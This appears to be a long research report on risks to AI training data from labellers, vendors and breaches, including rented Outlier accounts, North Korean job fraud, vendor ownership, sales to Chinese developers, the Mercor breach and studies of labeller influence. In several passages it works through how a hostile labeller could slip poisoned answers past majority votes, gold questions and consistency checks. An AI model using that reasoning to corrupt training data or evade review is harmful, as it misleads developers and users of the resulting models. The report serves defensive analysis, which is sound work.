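Some people working on Scale AI's platform Outlier use accounts that others signed up for. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation by Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers, describes a trade in labeller accounts on Facebook and WhatsApp. Outlier sets pay according to local wages, so an account registered in Europe or the United States earns far more than one registered in Kenya or India. Some people try to buy an account outright, while others do the work for the account's owner and split the pay.

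Sellers' claims and the number of accounts on offer are poor guides to the number in use, because part of this trade evidently exists to cheat buyers. One WhatsApp group had about 1,000 members, and a man calling himself Felix claimed to get ten false accounts a day ready for work. When the reporters tried to buy an account from another seller, they paid the $70 he asked for and then $30 more, but he demanded another $50 and never handed over an account.

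The evidence for account renting is better. The reporters posed as an account owner, offered workers 40% of the account's earnings, and spoke to six people in Kenya. One said he already used an account whose Canadian owner gave him 50%. Another supplied images with dates and project names from work on an Italian account. Many Kenyans had experience in data labelling because Remotasks operated there on a large scale until it closed its Kenyan business in March 2024.

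*AI training is booming*, a summary of reporting by Business Insider, describes a market that includes at least 100 Facebook groups offering real and fake accounts. It also reports about 40 removals for breaking Facebook's rules.

Bird and Schepers asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the work. A spokesperson did not answer directly. The company said in a statement that every contributor must pass identity verification, and that it monitors behaviour in real time and investigates suspicious accounts. There is some evidence that it does. A man called Mugo, who said he managed a team of labellers, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts for reasons he could not work out. An American student who works for Outlier in Germany also said it had begun banning many more people.

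If Mugo was telling the truth, one person controlled 40 accounts that were supposed to belong to separate people. Redundancy depends on labellers judging independently. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 labellers, sends each task to three of them at random and accepts the majority answer. Someone who controlled 40 of the accounts would cast at least two of the three votes on fewer than one task in 200. Specialised projects are more exposed because fewer labellers are qualified for them. If only 200 were qualified, the same 40 accounts would decide about one task in ten. Mugo and the others appear to have wanted only the pay, and AlgorithmWatch reports no case in which anyone used rented accounts to coordinate false answers.

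### The wider North Korean job scheme

There is much stronger evidence that North Koreans have worked under false names in other remote jobs for years. In April 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts sentenced Kejia Wang, of New Jersey, to nine years in prison for leading a fraud that placed North Korean IT workers at more than 100 American companies (Gerut, *North Korean IT workers are stealing remote jobs and raking in billions*, 2026). A year earlier, Gerut reported in *Thousands of North Korean IT workers have infiltrated the Fortune 500* (2025) that the largest American companies had hired thousands of such workers.

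Workers in another scheme collected $17.1 million in wages, according to *North Korea's Laptop Farm Scam* (Ticong, 2025). US prosecutors in Missouri have charged 14 North Koreans over a network that diverted $88 million. The Salvadoran newspaper La Página notes that most of the accused are in North Korea, where American police are unlikely to reach them.

Researchers at IBM X-Force and the security company Flare estimate that the North Korean IT worker scheme as a whole brings in about $500 million a year. They also found that an individual worker may earn more than $300,000 a year, according to Help Net Security's *Elite members of North Korean society fake their way into Western paychecks* (2026). Estimates from 2023 data put the workforce at 3,000 to 10,000 people, while a 2024 analysis that includes other kinds of work abroad puts it at more than 100,000.

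The workers' own files are the most direct evidence of motive. GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, found the private records of a North Korean who managed a group of programmers, probably in Beijing. The group earned $1.64 million between early 2022 and the third quarter of 2025, against a target of $1.88 million. More than 120 spreadsheets, presentations and other documents compared each member's income with a goal. Members earned an average of about $14,000 a quarter, or $56,000 a year. At that rate, it would take roughly 9,000 workers to earn $500 million, which is within the 2023 range, so the $300,000 earners are probably exceptions.

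Several companies have also counted the false identities that North Korean teams use. The security company Recorded Future studied a group it calls PurpleDelta, and ITPro's *‘The scale of PurpleDelta’s operation is easy to miss’* describes the group's work. *Okta warns of North Korean fraud in remote tech hiring* (Salivio, 2026) reports the results of an analysis by Okta, which sells identity software. GitLab found the files of a third team.

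| Investigation | False identities | Reach | Known access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded Future (ITPro) | At least 22 | Up to 60 job applications a day | At least 10 organisations |
| Okta (Salivio) | More than 130 | Over 5,000 organisations targeted | – |
| GitLab | At least 135 | More than 73,000 potential contacts on file | At least 48 private codebases |

The team GitLab studied recorded whether each identity had passed verification, and just over 40% of its attempts succeeded. Biometric Update's *Github reveals how North Korean hackers create synthetic identities to infiltrate businesses* credits this finding to GitHub, but the analysis is GitLab's. The attempts were on professional networking sites, not labelling platforms, so the rate is a poor guide to how often Persona would stop a false applicant at Mercor. The records also date from September 2024, early in the team's work. Even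 so, a team that produces identities in bulk needs only a few to pass.

Biometric Update also cites Pindrop, a fraud detection company, which found clear signs of fraud in one in six applicants for remote jobs and linked one in 343 to North Korea. A quarter of those linked to North Korea had used deepfakes (fabricated video or audio) during live interviews. Mercor's acceptance rate implies that it received 1.5 million to 3 million applications in 2025. At Pindrop's rate, about 4,400 to 8,700 of these would have been linked to North Korea. But Pindrop has a commercial interest in finding fraud, and Mercor's applicants may differ greatly from those of Pindrop's customers, so the calculation is a reason for Mercor to look for such applicants but cannot show how many it received.

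Interviews do little to stop an applicant who has help from a chatbot. PurpleDelta's members copied interviewers' questions into ChatGPT and read out the replies, sometimes with mistakes included. Mercor asks only a small percentage of applicants to share their screens, so it might miss someone who did the same in an interview with its AI system.

The scheme is also moving into fields where AI developers buy expert data. The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026) reported the change in August. A vendor that looked for North Koreans only among programmers could miss one who posed as a nurse. Checks after hiring matter too. *Suspected North Korean IT workers reached onboarding at companies with open data* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security company Material Security found suspected workers starting at firms where any new account could open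 sensitive files.

### Whether a paid placement could become a means of influence

In these cases the workers' main purpose was to earn wages for the North Korean government, although some also stole information or used it for extortion. PurpleDelta's members recorded internal meetings and copied source code. GitLab's identity team kept copies of the private code it worked on. No one has publicly reported a North Korean worker changing training data to influence a model.

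Still, people who already have access might later receive different orders. The Beijing group's records offer some support for this. In 2020, its manager's reviews of members' performance covered income, household chores, donations to disaster relief in North Korea and loyalty to party values. He also held the login details for each member's workstation. The members were not independent freelancers, and they would probably have found it hard to refuse an instruction.

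North Korean workers have also carried out other tasks alongside paid work. In July 2025 GitLab found the notes of an operator who sent malicious code to software developers while apparently doing contract programming. The operator had a list of more than 1,000 names and recorded 88 people as having run the code. Another worker, probably based in Moscow, got a job at a small American technology agency in 2025 and then did work for five other organisations. A labelling vendor similarly gives its workers access to several customers, so one successful application could lead to work for more than one AI developer.

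However, useful results are harder to get by changing a model than by stealing files. A thief needs to copy a file only once and can immediately see what it contains. A labeller who wanted to influence a model would have to get false items past review, probably several on a particular subject, and then wait for the developer to train on them. The labeller might never learn whether the attempt had worked, because projects have code names and developers mix data from several sources.

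The suspected workers at Mercor were also mainly programmers. Programming tasks offer little chance to slant a model's answers about a border dispute, and a reviewer can often run the code to see whether it works. A more plausible form of sabotage would be working code with a security weakness. The employment records cannot show whether a few such examples would teach a model to write insecure code.

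Tampering would also put the income at risk. The Beijing group earned about $470,000 a year, and a vendor that discovered deliberate sabotage would probably examine every related account. North Korea might accept losing that income for a valuable enough target. The loss would also be smaller than before, because the group's earnings fell to their lowest recorded level in the third quarter of 2025. But the documents GitLab describes set targets only for income, not for influence.

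The North Korean cases are better evidence of whether other governments could get workers into these jobs than of what those governments would want. Sanctions bar North Koreans from most of the jobs, yet thousands have found work by hiding their identities. A government whose citizens can apply legally would not need false documents, and it might care much more about what models output than about the wages.

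Vendors could test for tampering more directly than reporters can. When Mercor or Outlier closes an account for false identity, it could compare the account's work with other labellers' answers to the same tasks. Careless or unqualified people would tend to make scattered mistakes. Errors that repeatedly favoured one country, company or insecure coding practice would justify a closer look, but would not prove that a government was behind them.

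## Owners, foreign customers and breaches at the labelling companies

A labeller affects only their own items, but the people who run a vendor decide whom to hire, what instructions labellers follow and what goes to the developer. The account manager whom Mercor dismissed for fraud had some of this power over Anthropic's data, and an owner would have much more. A foreign customer that provided a large part of a vendor's income might also gain some influence. A hacker could read the vendor's data, or perhaps alter it, without getting anyone hired.

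### Ownership

*Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) argues for treating vendor ownership as a national security question. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group where Rachel Hovde is policy director, published the white paper in September 2025. The paper's proposals are mainly for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that handles export controls.

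Hovde describes three risks. First, a foreign investor in an American vendor could obtain valuable datasets and developers' trade secrets, because vendors work closely with developers and often know which abilities a model lacks. Second, American developers could come to depend on vendors that a rival country controls, and those vendors could withhold data or, in the worst case, poison it to sabotage American models. Third, a rival country's vendors could dominate the world market, leaving the United States with little insight into how other countries train their models.

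Hovde discusses poisoning in only a couple of sentences of the white paper. She names no vendor that has delivered poisoned data and does not estimate how much it would take to change a model. She argues that control of a vendor would provide the means to poison data, which is a reasonable inference. An owner could slant the written instructions for a whole project, and honest labellers would follow them. Having several people label the same item would not expose the slant, because they would all have the same instructions.

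An owner would also have more to lose than a labeller. A vendor can earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year from a few developers, and would probably lose all of these customers if one found deliberate sabotage. Hovde therefore considers foreign vendors generally safe to buy from if they have a stronger incentive to protect their reputations than to supply bad data for a government, and if the United States does not depend on them for any critical type of data. A vendor's incentives are hard for a customer to check, because a government may be able to threaten the owners privately.

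Scale AI shows how developers react when they distrust an owner. Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake and hired Scale AI's founder, Alexandr Wang, and several other important employees, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Other customers questioned Scale AI's neutrality, and OpenAI and Google left without any order from a regulator. They had reason to fear that a competitor would learn their plans, but no report suggests that they expected Meta to poison their data. They could react quickly because the sale was public, whereas a developer might never hear of a small stake that a foreign government held through an investment fund.

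### Toloka's change of owners

Toloka's ownership has changed more than most vendors'. Olga Megorskaya founded it in 2014 inside Yandex, the Russian internet company, as a marketplace for small tasks that improved search results and other software. Yandex's parent company was registered in the Netherlands, but most of its business was in Russia. In July 2024 the parent sold its Russian operations, including Toloka's, to Russian investors. It kept the international part of Toloka and renamed itself Nebius Group. In May 2025 Bezos Expeditions, Jeff Bezos's investment firm, led a $72 million funding round for Toloka. Toloka is now a separate company based in Amsterdam, with Nebius as its majority shareholder.

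The lists of Toloka's customers that include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic date from 2025, after the sale, so they do not show that any of these companies bought data while Toloka still had a Russian business. There is also no public evidence that Yandex or the Russian government used Toloka to change a model.

There is some evidence that Toloka's workforce also served the Russian state. In March 2024 critics accused the company's Russian division of helping to develop facial recognition software that Russia used to find and arrest protesters after the death of Alexei Navalny. Even if the accusation is right, the labellers were helping to build a product for Russian use, which did not require deceiving a foreign developer.

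A developer that bought data from Toloka before the company changed owners in July 2024 would still have had that data afterwards. The new ownership could make future deliveries more trustworthy, but only the developer could check the data it had already trained on.

### Proposals for investment review and supply-chain powers

Hovde proposes separate measures for foreign investment in American vendors and for purchases from foreign ones. She wants to require foreign investors in American labelling companies to notify the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a Treasury-led group of government agencies that already reviews some foreign investments for security risks. Covering every such investment would require a rule change. But she thinks the government could probably use existing definitions, with new guidance, to cover vendors whose data trains models for work relevant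 to national security or critical infrastructure.

She also wants officials to assess investments together, because five purchases of small medical labelling companies by related investors could reveal a government's attempt to control the market for medical data, even if each purchase looks harmless on its own.

Hovde would use the Commerce Department's powers over information and communications technology and services (ICTS) to deal with some foreign vendors that sell to American developers. These powers let the department block certain transactions with companies under a foreign adversary's control. She would reserve them for vendors that a competitor country controls and that seek a prominent role in the American market, especially in data for industry, infrastructure or national security.

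The proposed CFIUS requirement would not have applied to Toloka, because it was never an American company and the Bezos investment was American money going into a Dutch one. The ICTS powers would have suited the case better while Toloka's parent still had most of its business in Russia. Neither measure would stop a foreign agent who applied to an American vendor as an ordinary labeller.

Hovde argues against wider restrictions because American developers need data from many countries and fields, and cutting off foreign vendors would leave gaps in their models' knowledge. If Indian vendors keep growing, for example, she would rather the United States were a bigger customer than China, because the United States could then press them to improve their security and keep sensitive data from the Chinese government.

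### American vendors' sales to China

In August 2026 Anna Tong reported in Forbes that American vendors were selling training data to Chinese developers as well as to OpenAI and Anthropic. Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu* summarises the investigation. Documents obtained by Forbes show Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing working with large Chinese technology groups, including Tencent, Alibaba, Ant Group and ByteDance. Some vendors declined to discuss these relationships, and others said they do not disclose their customers. King's *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (2026) reports that none of the four answered the New York Post's questions.

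Forbes also reported that China's six largest AI developers spend about $500 million a year on American labelling companies. The figure is an estimate from unnamed people in the industry. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* points out that it covers more than reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where models practise scored tasks, and that there is no separate estimate for those.

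The revenue figures for individual vendors account for less than a fifth of the total. Chinese developers provide at least $50 million of AfterQuery's recurring revenue and provided about 2% of Mercor's in the second quarter of 2026, according to Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026), which repeats Forbes's findings from an advocacy group's report. Mercor's revenue was then running at $2 billion a year, so 2% would be about $40 million a year. The remaining $410 million or so would have to come from Surge AI, Turing and smaller vendors. This is possible, since Surge AI alone had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024, but no published figures confirm it.

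ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* provides separate evidence of the trade, identifying at least nine American vendors that sell to Chinese developers. ChinaTalk saw data showing that Mercor had sold Alibaba environments for software engineering, and an anonymous source at a Chinese developer said that the developer buys from Mercor and Surge AI.

Mercor no longer disputes that it has Chinese customers. In December 2026, Куликова reported in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that Brendan Foody had confirmed it during a public quarrel with the founders of micro1 and Scale AI. He said these customers bring in less than 1% of revenue and denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. His figure and Forbes's could both be right. If Mercor took in $350 million in the second quarter, 2% of that was $7 million, which would be just under 1% of a quarter's revenue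 at Mercor's later rate of $3 billion a year. Still, two people with knowledge of Mercor's plans told The Information that the company intends to open an office in Asia and win more customers there, including Chinese developers (*Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*).

Vendors have a strong reason to resell environments and off-the-shelf datasets, because another copy costs almost nothing and the product loses value as models improve. ChinaTalk reports that American developers may pay four or five times as much for an exclusive product. Even after an exclusive sale, the vendor's staff can use what they learned to build something similar for the next customer.

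### Why exports are different from poisoning

When Mercor sells a dataset to Alibaba, OpenAI's copy does not change. Most critics of the trade object that it may help Chinese developers catch up. Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, told the New York Post that companies should not hold US government contracts while helping a firm the Pentagon has designated as a Chinese military company. Surge AI has worked for the US Air Force and Army, and Forbes reported that it supplies Tencent, which received that designation in 2025 and disputes it. A ban on such sales would keep expertise out of China but would not stop false training data from reaching an American model.

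Exports could still help someone poison a model, though the evidence for this is much weaker. If a buyer had the same off-the-shelf dataset as an American developer, they could study what the American model learns from and find where the data is thin. This would make it easier to choose a subject to target, but the buyer would still need a way to get false items into later deliveries.

Dependence on foreign revenue might give a labelling company a reason to give in to a foreign customer's demands. AfterQuery reportedly gets about half of its $100 million in annual revenue from China. If one Chinese customer accounted for most of that, its threat to leave would be serious, and it might ask for details of American developers' orders. Asking AfterQuery to plant false data would be far riskier for both companies, because AfterQuery would endanger the other half of its revenue by agreeing. Mercor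 has much less reason to give in. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports that about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models). Only a small part of that can have come from China.

Resale could also work in the opposite direction. Suppose a Chinese developer ordered a set of history questions with rubrics reflecting its government's views, and the vendor later sold the same set to an American developer. The slant would then enter the American model through an ordinary purchase, even if nobody at the vendor intended harm. Nobody has reported such a case, and ChinaTalk describes products moving from American customers to Chinese ones. A vendor that sells finished datasets widely could prevent this kind of transfer fairly easily by telling each buyer who commissioned the work.

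Some vendors also employ labellers in China. Hovde gives the example of Sapien, which is based in San Francisco but has many of its labellers in China. She says vendors are attracted partly by cheap loans and office space from the Chinese government, and notes that Chinese developers sometimes have to use data processed in mainland China. If those labellers also worked on American orders, the Chinese government could try to get them to alter the data. However, Hovde says many of these operations serve the Chinese market, and she cites no evidence that anyone has used one to tamper with an American dataset.

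### The breach at Mercor

In late March 2026 attackers reached Mercor through LiteLLM, free software that lets a program send requests to many companies' models in the same way. This was a supply-chain attack, in which attackers compromise software to reach the companies that install it. On 30 March a group called Lapsus$ claimed to have taken four terabytes of Mercor's data.

The list of stolen data comes mainly from Lapsus$. Kannegieter reports that the data allegedly included candidates' profiles and personal details, video interviews, source code and company secrets. The group reportedly asked $1 million for a non-exclusive copy, so it had a reason to make the data sound valuable. Kannegieter says it is unclear how much of the data was about people and how much was labelled work or information about developers' methods.

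The amount of data stolen does not show whether it included Mercor's rubrics. A 20-minute video interview might take up about 200 megabytes, so 20,000 interviews would fill four terabytes. Written instructions are so much smaller that every rubric Mercor has ever used might take up a small fraction of one per cent of the total.

Meta paused its contracts with Mercor within days, reportedly because it feared that the breach had exposed secrets about how developers build their models. It had not resumed work by late July, according to 茄子. Yet Mercor's revenue kept growing, and its annual rate in June was about twice that at the start of the year. Demand from other customers evidently made up for the loss of a major one, which suggests that market pressure alone may not make vendors secure.

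People whose data Mercor held also filed at least seven class actions against the company in two weeks, according to Kommersant's *ИИ-компанию Mercor обвинили в раскрытии персональных данных работников партнерам*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. One suit alleges that Mercor collected biographical and biometric information, interview recordings and data from monitoring software, and passed them to its partners. The suits also accuse Mercor of training its customers' models on material that may belong to other companies. Mercor called the allegations speculative and promised to contest them in court. Kommersant mentions no claim that anyone altered training data.

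### Whether leaked instructions would help a poisoner

If the thieves did obtain labelling instructions, these would help a poisoner less than it first appears. Every labeller on a project needs the instructions to do the work, so a hostile labeller would receive them on joining. A large project such as Musen can have thousands of labellers. Someone outside the company could practise with a stolen copy, but would still have to get hired before submitting anything. Instructions also go out of date quickly, since developers often change their orders within weeks.

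Labelling documents have leaked before. The encyclopedia article *Surge AI* cites two July 2025 reports, by Inc. and Business Insider, on exposed documents from Surge AI's projects. There is no public evidence that anyone used the documents to poison a model.

The answers to gold questions would be more useful, because vendors keep them from labellers. Suppose one task in ten is a gold question, and a labeller gives false answers to a fifth of 200 tasks without knowing which are tests. The labeller would have only about a 1% chance of giving no false answers to the 20 gold questions. With a stolen list, the same labeller could answer all 20 correctly and falsify only other tasks. This advantage would last only until the vendor discovered the theft and replaced the questions.

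A stolen list of customers and project names could help an attacker more, because vendors give projects code names that make it hard to target a particular developer. Personal records might stay useful for even longer, because people cannot change their faces or work histories as easily as a vendor can change a gold question. Stolen profiles and interviews could help someone apply under another person's name, as the suspected North Korean workers at Mercor had reportedly begun to do well before the breach.

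Most seriously, an intruder could change data as well as copy it. Someone who could edit a vendor's files after review might alter a rubric or reverse preference comparisons without passing an interview or facing a reviewer. No report indicates that this happened at Mercor, and permission to read files does not always include permission to change them. Mercor and its customers could check for such changes by comparing the delivered data with copies from before the breach, but neither has published any such comparison.

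## Studies of how labellers' opinions and shortcuts shape models

Labellers who mean no harm still influence the models they help to train. Their opinions can enter a model through demonstrations and preference comparisons, and some labellers save time by submitting a chatbot's answers as their own. Measurements of these effects provide a baseline for judging deliberate influence. They indicate how strongly a model responds to the opinions in its data and how much labellers ordinarily disagree, since that disagreement could hide a hostile labeller.

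### Model opinions before and after tuning

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. It compared the models' answers with those of 60 groups of Americans, such as Democrats or people over 65. Its alignment score is based on how far one set of answers would have to move along the scale of options to match the other, and a perfect match scores 1. If everyone in a group chose the first of four options and the model always chose the second, the score would be 0.67. If the model always chose the fourth, the score would be 0.

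The base model davinci had learned only from internet text, while OpenAI had also trained text-davinci-003 on human feedback.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderates | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberals | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The tuned model matched every group less well, but the drop was smallest for liberals and people with high incomes. The gap between liberals and conservatives grew from 0.001 to 0.038. A simpler explanation for the general drop is that text-davinci-003 usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, whereas people within any group disagree.

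The tuned model's opinions were closest to those of educated, liberal Americans. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained with human feedback, describes a similar group of labellers. Most were young people with college degrees, and almost none were over 65. But Santurkar and colleagues warn that they cannot work out who the labellers were from a model's opinions, because OpenAI has not published the data or described the workforce behind its commercial models. AI21's tuned model stayed close to its base models, so feedback does not always shift a model's opinions in this way.

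Newer models have moved in the same direction. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, gave the base and tuned versions of three models 46 policy questions from a 2022 US election survey. On their scale, strong Republicans average about +4.2 and strong Democrats about −3.1. Tuning moved Llama 3.1 70B left by 1.0 point, Falcon 3 by 2.9 and Qwen 2.5 7B by 3.4, which is almost half the distance between the two groups.

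Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that the models' political lean comes more from tuning than from web text. However, tuning combines demonstrations, comparisons and the developer's own rules, and they did not test these separately. Part of the shift may also come from tuning making the models' answers more consistent, which could have strengthened a slight lean that was already there. The base models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, which averages out near the centre, while the tuned models answered about as consistently as strong partisans.

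The left lean found in models may also depend on how researchers test for it. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B complete 84 unfinished sentences. The base version attacked Medicare for All but argued for abortion access, while the tuned version gave balanced descriptions of both. Tam suggests that earlier researchers may have found a left lean because their tests forced models to pick a side. The study covered only one small model. The internal patterns that distinguish the two parties remained in that model after tuning, so a balanced answer to one prompt doesn't rule out a slanted answer to another.

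Two other comparisons make it harder to blame individual labellers for models' opinions. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) reports that different reward models consistently favour the opinions of the same social groups. Either similar labellers or similar web text could cause this. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) reports no significant correlation between models' political leanings and those of their tuning data. This was a secondary analysis, so it is only modest evidence against a link.

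### Experiments that change the opinions or the labellers

Controlled experiments give clearer evidence of cause. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, chose survey questions that the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answered differently. They built 11 training sets that differed only in their mix of opinions, with one group's share of the answers rising from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They then trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each set.

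When the models answered directly, they gave the majority's answers more often than the training data did. A model trained on 70% Democratic answers, for example, sided with Democrats more than 70% of the time on questions covered in training. This exaggeration was much weaker when the models reasoned before answering. On questions outside the training data, the models' opinions shifted in the same direction but less, and the shift levelled off once one group supplied more than about 70% of the answers.

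This exaggeration works against a small hostile group, though it would help one that supplied most of the answers on a subject. If the group supplied 10% of the answers, the model would tend to follow it less than 10% of the time. But Liu and colleagues trained their models only on opinion questions. A real dataset also contains code, medicine and everyday requests, so their percentages cannot be used to work out how many labellers a hostile group would need.

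A second round of supervised fine-tuning on balanced opinions restored balance, whatever slant the model had learned first. But direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the main model on comparisons without a separate reward model, left models close to where they had started when the data was balanced. Correcting a strong slant with DPO took a clear majority of opposing answers. A developer that discovered a slant might therefore have to do more than add an equal amount of honest data.

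In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) also found that demonstrations have a strong effect. They trained Llama and Qwen models on public datasets and had GPT-4o classify their answers to 550 contested questions. On immigration, one set of demonstrations raised a small Llama model's average probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, and nearly all of the change came in the first tenth of training. Another set raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points.

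Later training on ordinary preference comparisons usually changed the models' positions less, because the two answers in a pair tended to express similar values. On climate change, however, one algorithm raised the probability of a supportive answer by 27 points, while DPO raised it by 1 point on the same data. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs whose answers clearly differed in values, training on them could also reshape the model's positions. A labeller who writes demonstrations therefore probably has more influence over a model's politics than one who chooses between two similar answers.

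When researchers used real people's ratings, the effects of political background were fairly small. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender, then trained separate models on feedback from different groups (*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*). Models trained on liberals' and conservatives' ratings differed by 0.049 in their scores for emotional awareness. Models trained on women's ratings had toxicity scores 0.035 lower than those trained on men's.

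The researchers' choice of how to combine ratings mattered more than the labellers' gender. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, while training on the majority verdict reduced it by 0.158. That gap of 0.084 is more than twice the difference between women's and men's ratings. A developer can therefore change a model noticeably by combining the same people's answers differently.

A model's developer can also choose whose answers to use. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) trained Llama models either on everyone's ratings in a public dataset or only on those of 145 people selected to resemble US adults. The models trained on the smaller group's ratings were better at following 75 principles that a representative group of Americans had helped write, and the advantage grew with model size. The researchers did not change any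 ratings, which suggests that selecting the workforce can itself be a form of influence.

### How often honest labellers agree

A vendor can notice an unusual labeller more easily when honest labellers agree, but on many tasks they agree only moderately. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had chosen at random. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement scored 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.348 for the arts. *TaP* (2025) reports higher agreement among its human labellers, at almost 80%.

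People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. When their original preference was only slight, they chose the same answer in 17 of 29 cases (59%). The sample is small, but it suggests that one changed answer is very weak evidence of dishonesty.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some labellers have no real opinion and answer only because the task requires it. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent labellers, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, so the inconsistency isn't just random noise that cancels out. A vendor that dismissed its inconsistent labellers could therefore change the slant of its data by accident. It might also keep a hostile labeller,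 because someone who follows a fixed political rule can be very consistent.

The agreement rate gives a rough idea of how well a dishonest labeller could hide. Suppose that one answer in each pair is better and that all honest labellers are equally good at spotting it. If two of them agree 71.4% of the time, each picks the better answer about 83% of the time. Over 100 comparisons, an honest labeller would pick the worse answer about 17 times, while one who reversed every tenth choice would do so about 24 times. By chance, about 5.5% of honest labellers would pick the worse answer 24 or more times.

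On clear-cut tasks, where honest labellers choose wrongly only 2% of the time, the same dishonesty would raise the number of wrong choices in 100 comparisons from 2 to about 12, and almost no honest labeller would make that many. Over 1,000 comparisons, the dishonest labeller would also stand out on difficult tasks. But the vendor would need other people's answers to the same tasks, and projects often end within days or weeks. Someone who reversed choices only on a subject that rarely came up could stay hidden for longer.

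### Answers copied from chatbots

Some labellers use language models to produce their answers. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise abstracts. Using keystroke records and a classifier for machine-written text, they estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model.

The task was small and well suited to a chatbot, and Veselovsky and colleagues warn that the rate may not apply to other work. The rate could be lower among today's specialists because vendors monitor their screens, or higher because chatbots have become much better. Mercor has caught some contractors using AI, but the article carried by Mint doesn't include a rate.

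Labellers who copy their answers from ChatGPT might even improve the data when the task is simple classification. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) had ChatGPT classify tweets and news articles. It was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than Mechanical Turk workers and cost about a thirtieth as much.

The bigger problem is that the answers are no longer independent. In *TaP*, language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, well above the rate for the human labellers. If 33–46% of labellers consulted the same chatbot and a vendor sent each task to three labellers at random, at least two of the three would have copied its answer on about 25–44% of tasks. If the chatbot answered consistently, its answer would win the majority vote on all of those tasks. The vendor would see high agreement and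 could easily mistake it for reliability.

Answers copied from a chatbot can also carry its opinions into a new model. Demonstrations taken from conversations with GPT-3.5, which often avoids taking sides, made Bhatia and colleagues' models more neutral on immigration. Liu and colleagues trained smaller models on material produced by models with a known slant, and the slant carried over even when the material contained no explicit opinion questions. Careless copying could therefore give the company behind a popular chatbot some influence over other developers' models, without anyone trying to infiltrate a vendor.

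### Political instructions at xAI

A developer can also tell labellers which political judgements to make. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on 'woke'* describes how xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, instructs its labellers, whom it calls tutors. Business Insider saw internal documents and spoke to seven current and former employees. In a training document, xAI told tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture", and one sample prompt was about whether it is possible to be racist against white people. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* repeats Business Insider's finding that xAI told reviewers to challenge the chatbot's answers on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics.

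This was company policy, so it is evidence of deliberate political influence through labelling but not of infiltration. A slanted model may therefore reflect only what its developer asked for.

How much the tutors changed Grok is unclear. The New York Times asked the chatbot 41 political questions over time. By 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of them and to the left on about a third, according to a passage quoted by FlowingData. But The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* attributes the rightward shift to changes in the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation starts. xAI could make those changes in minutes without any labellers.

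Still, written instructions can probably outweigh labellers' own opinions. Suppose 1,000 labellers each judge 20 answers on a disputed subject, and an instruction changes one judgement in ten. That would alter 2,000 judgements in the same direction. Fifty hostile labellers who falsified every judgement could alter at most 1,000. Honest labellers' opinions also partly cancel each other out, and reviewers working from the same instructions would correct labellers who ignored them.

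Instructions probably matter most when the criteria are vague. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one labeller may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. A developer that tells labellers which meaning to use can change thousands of judgements without asking anyone to lie. The size of this effect is uncertain, because Ali, Liu and their colleagues varied the labellers or the opinions in the data but did not test different political instructions on the same people.

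## Experiments that corrupt preference comparisons

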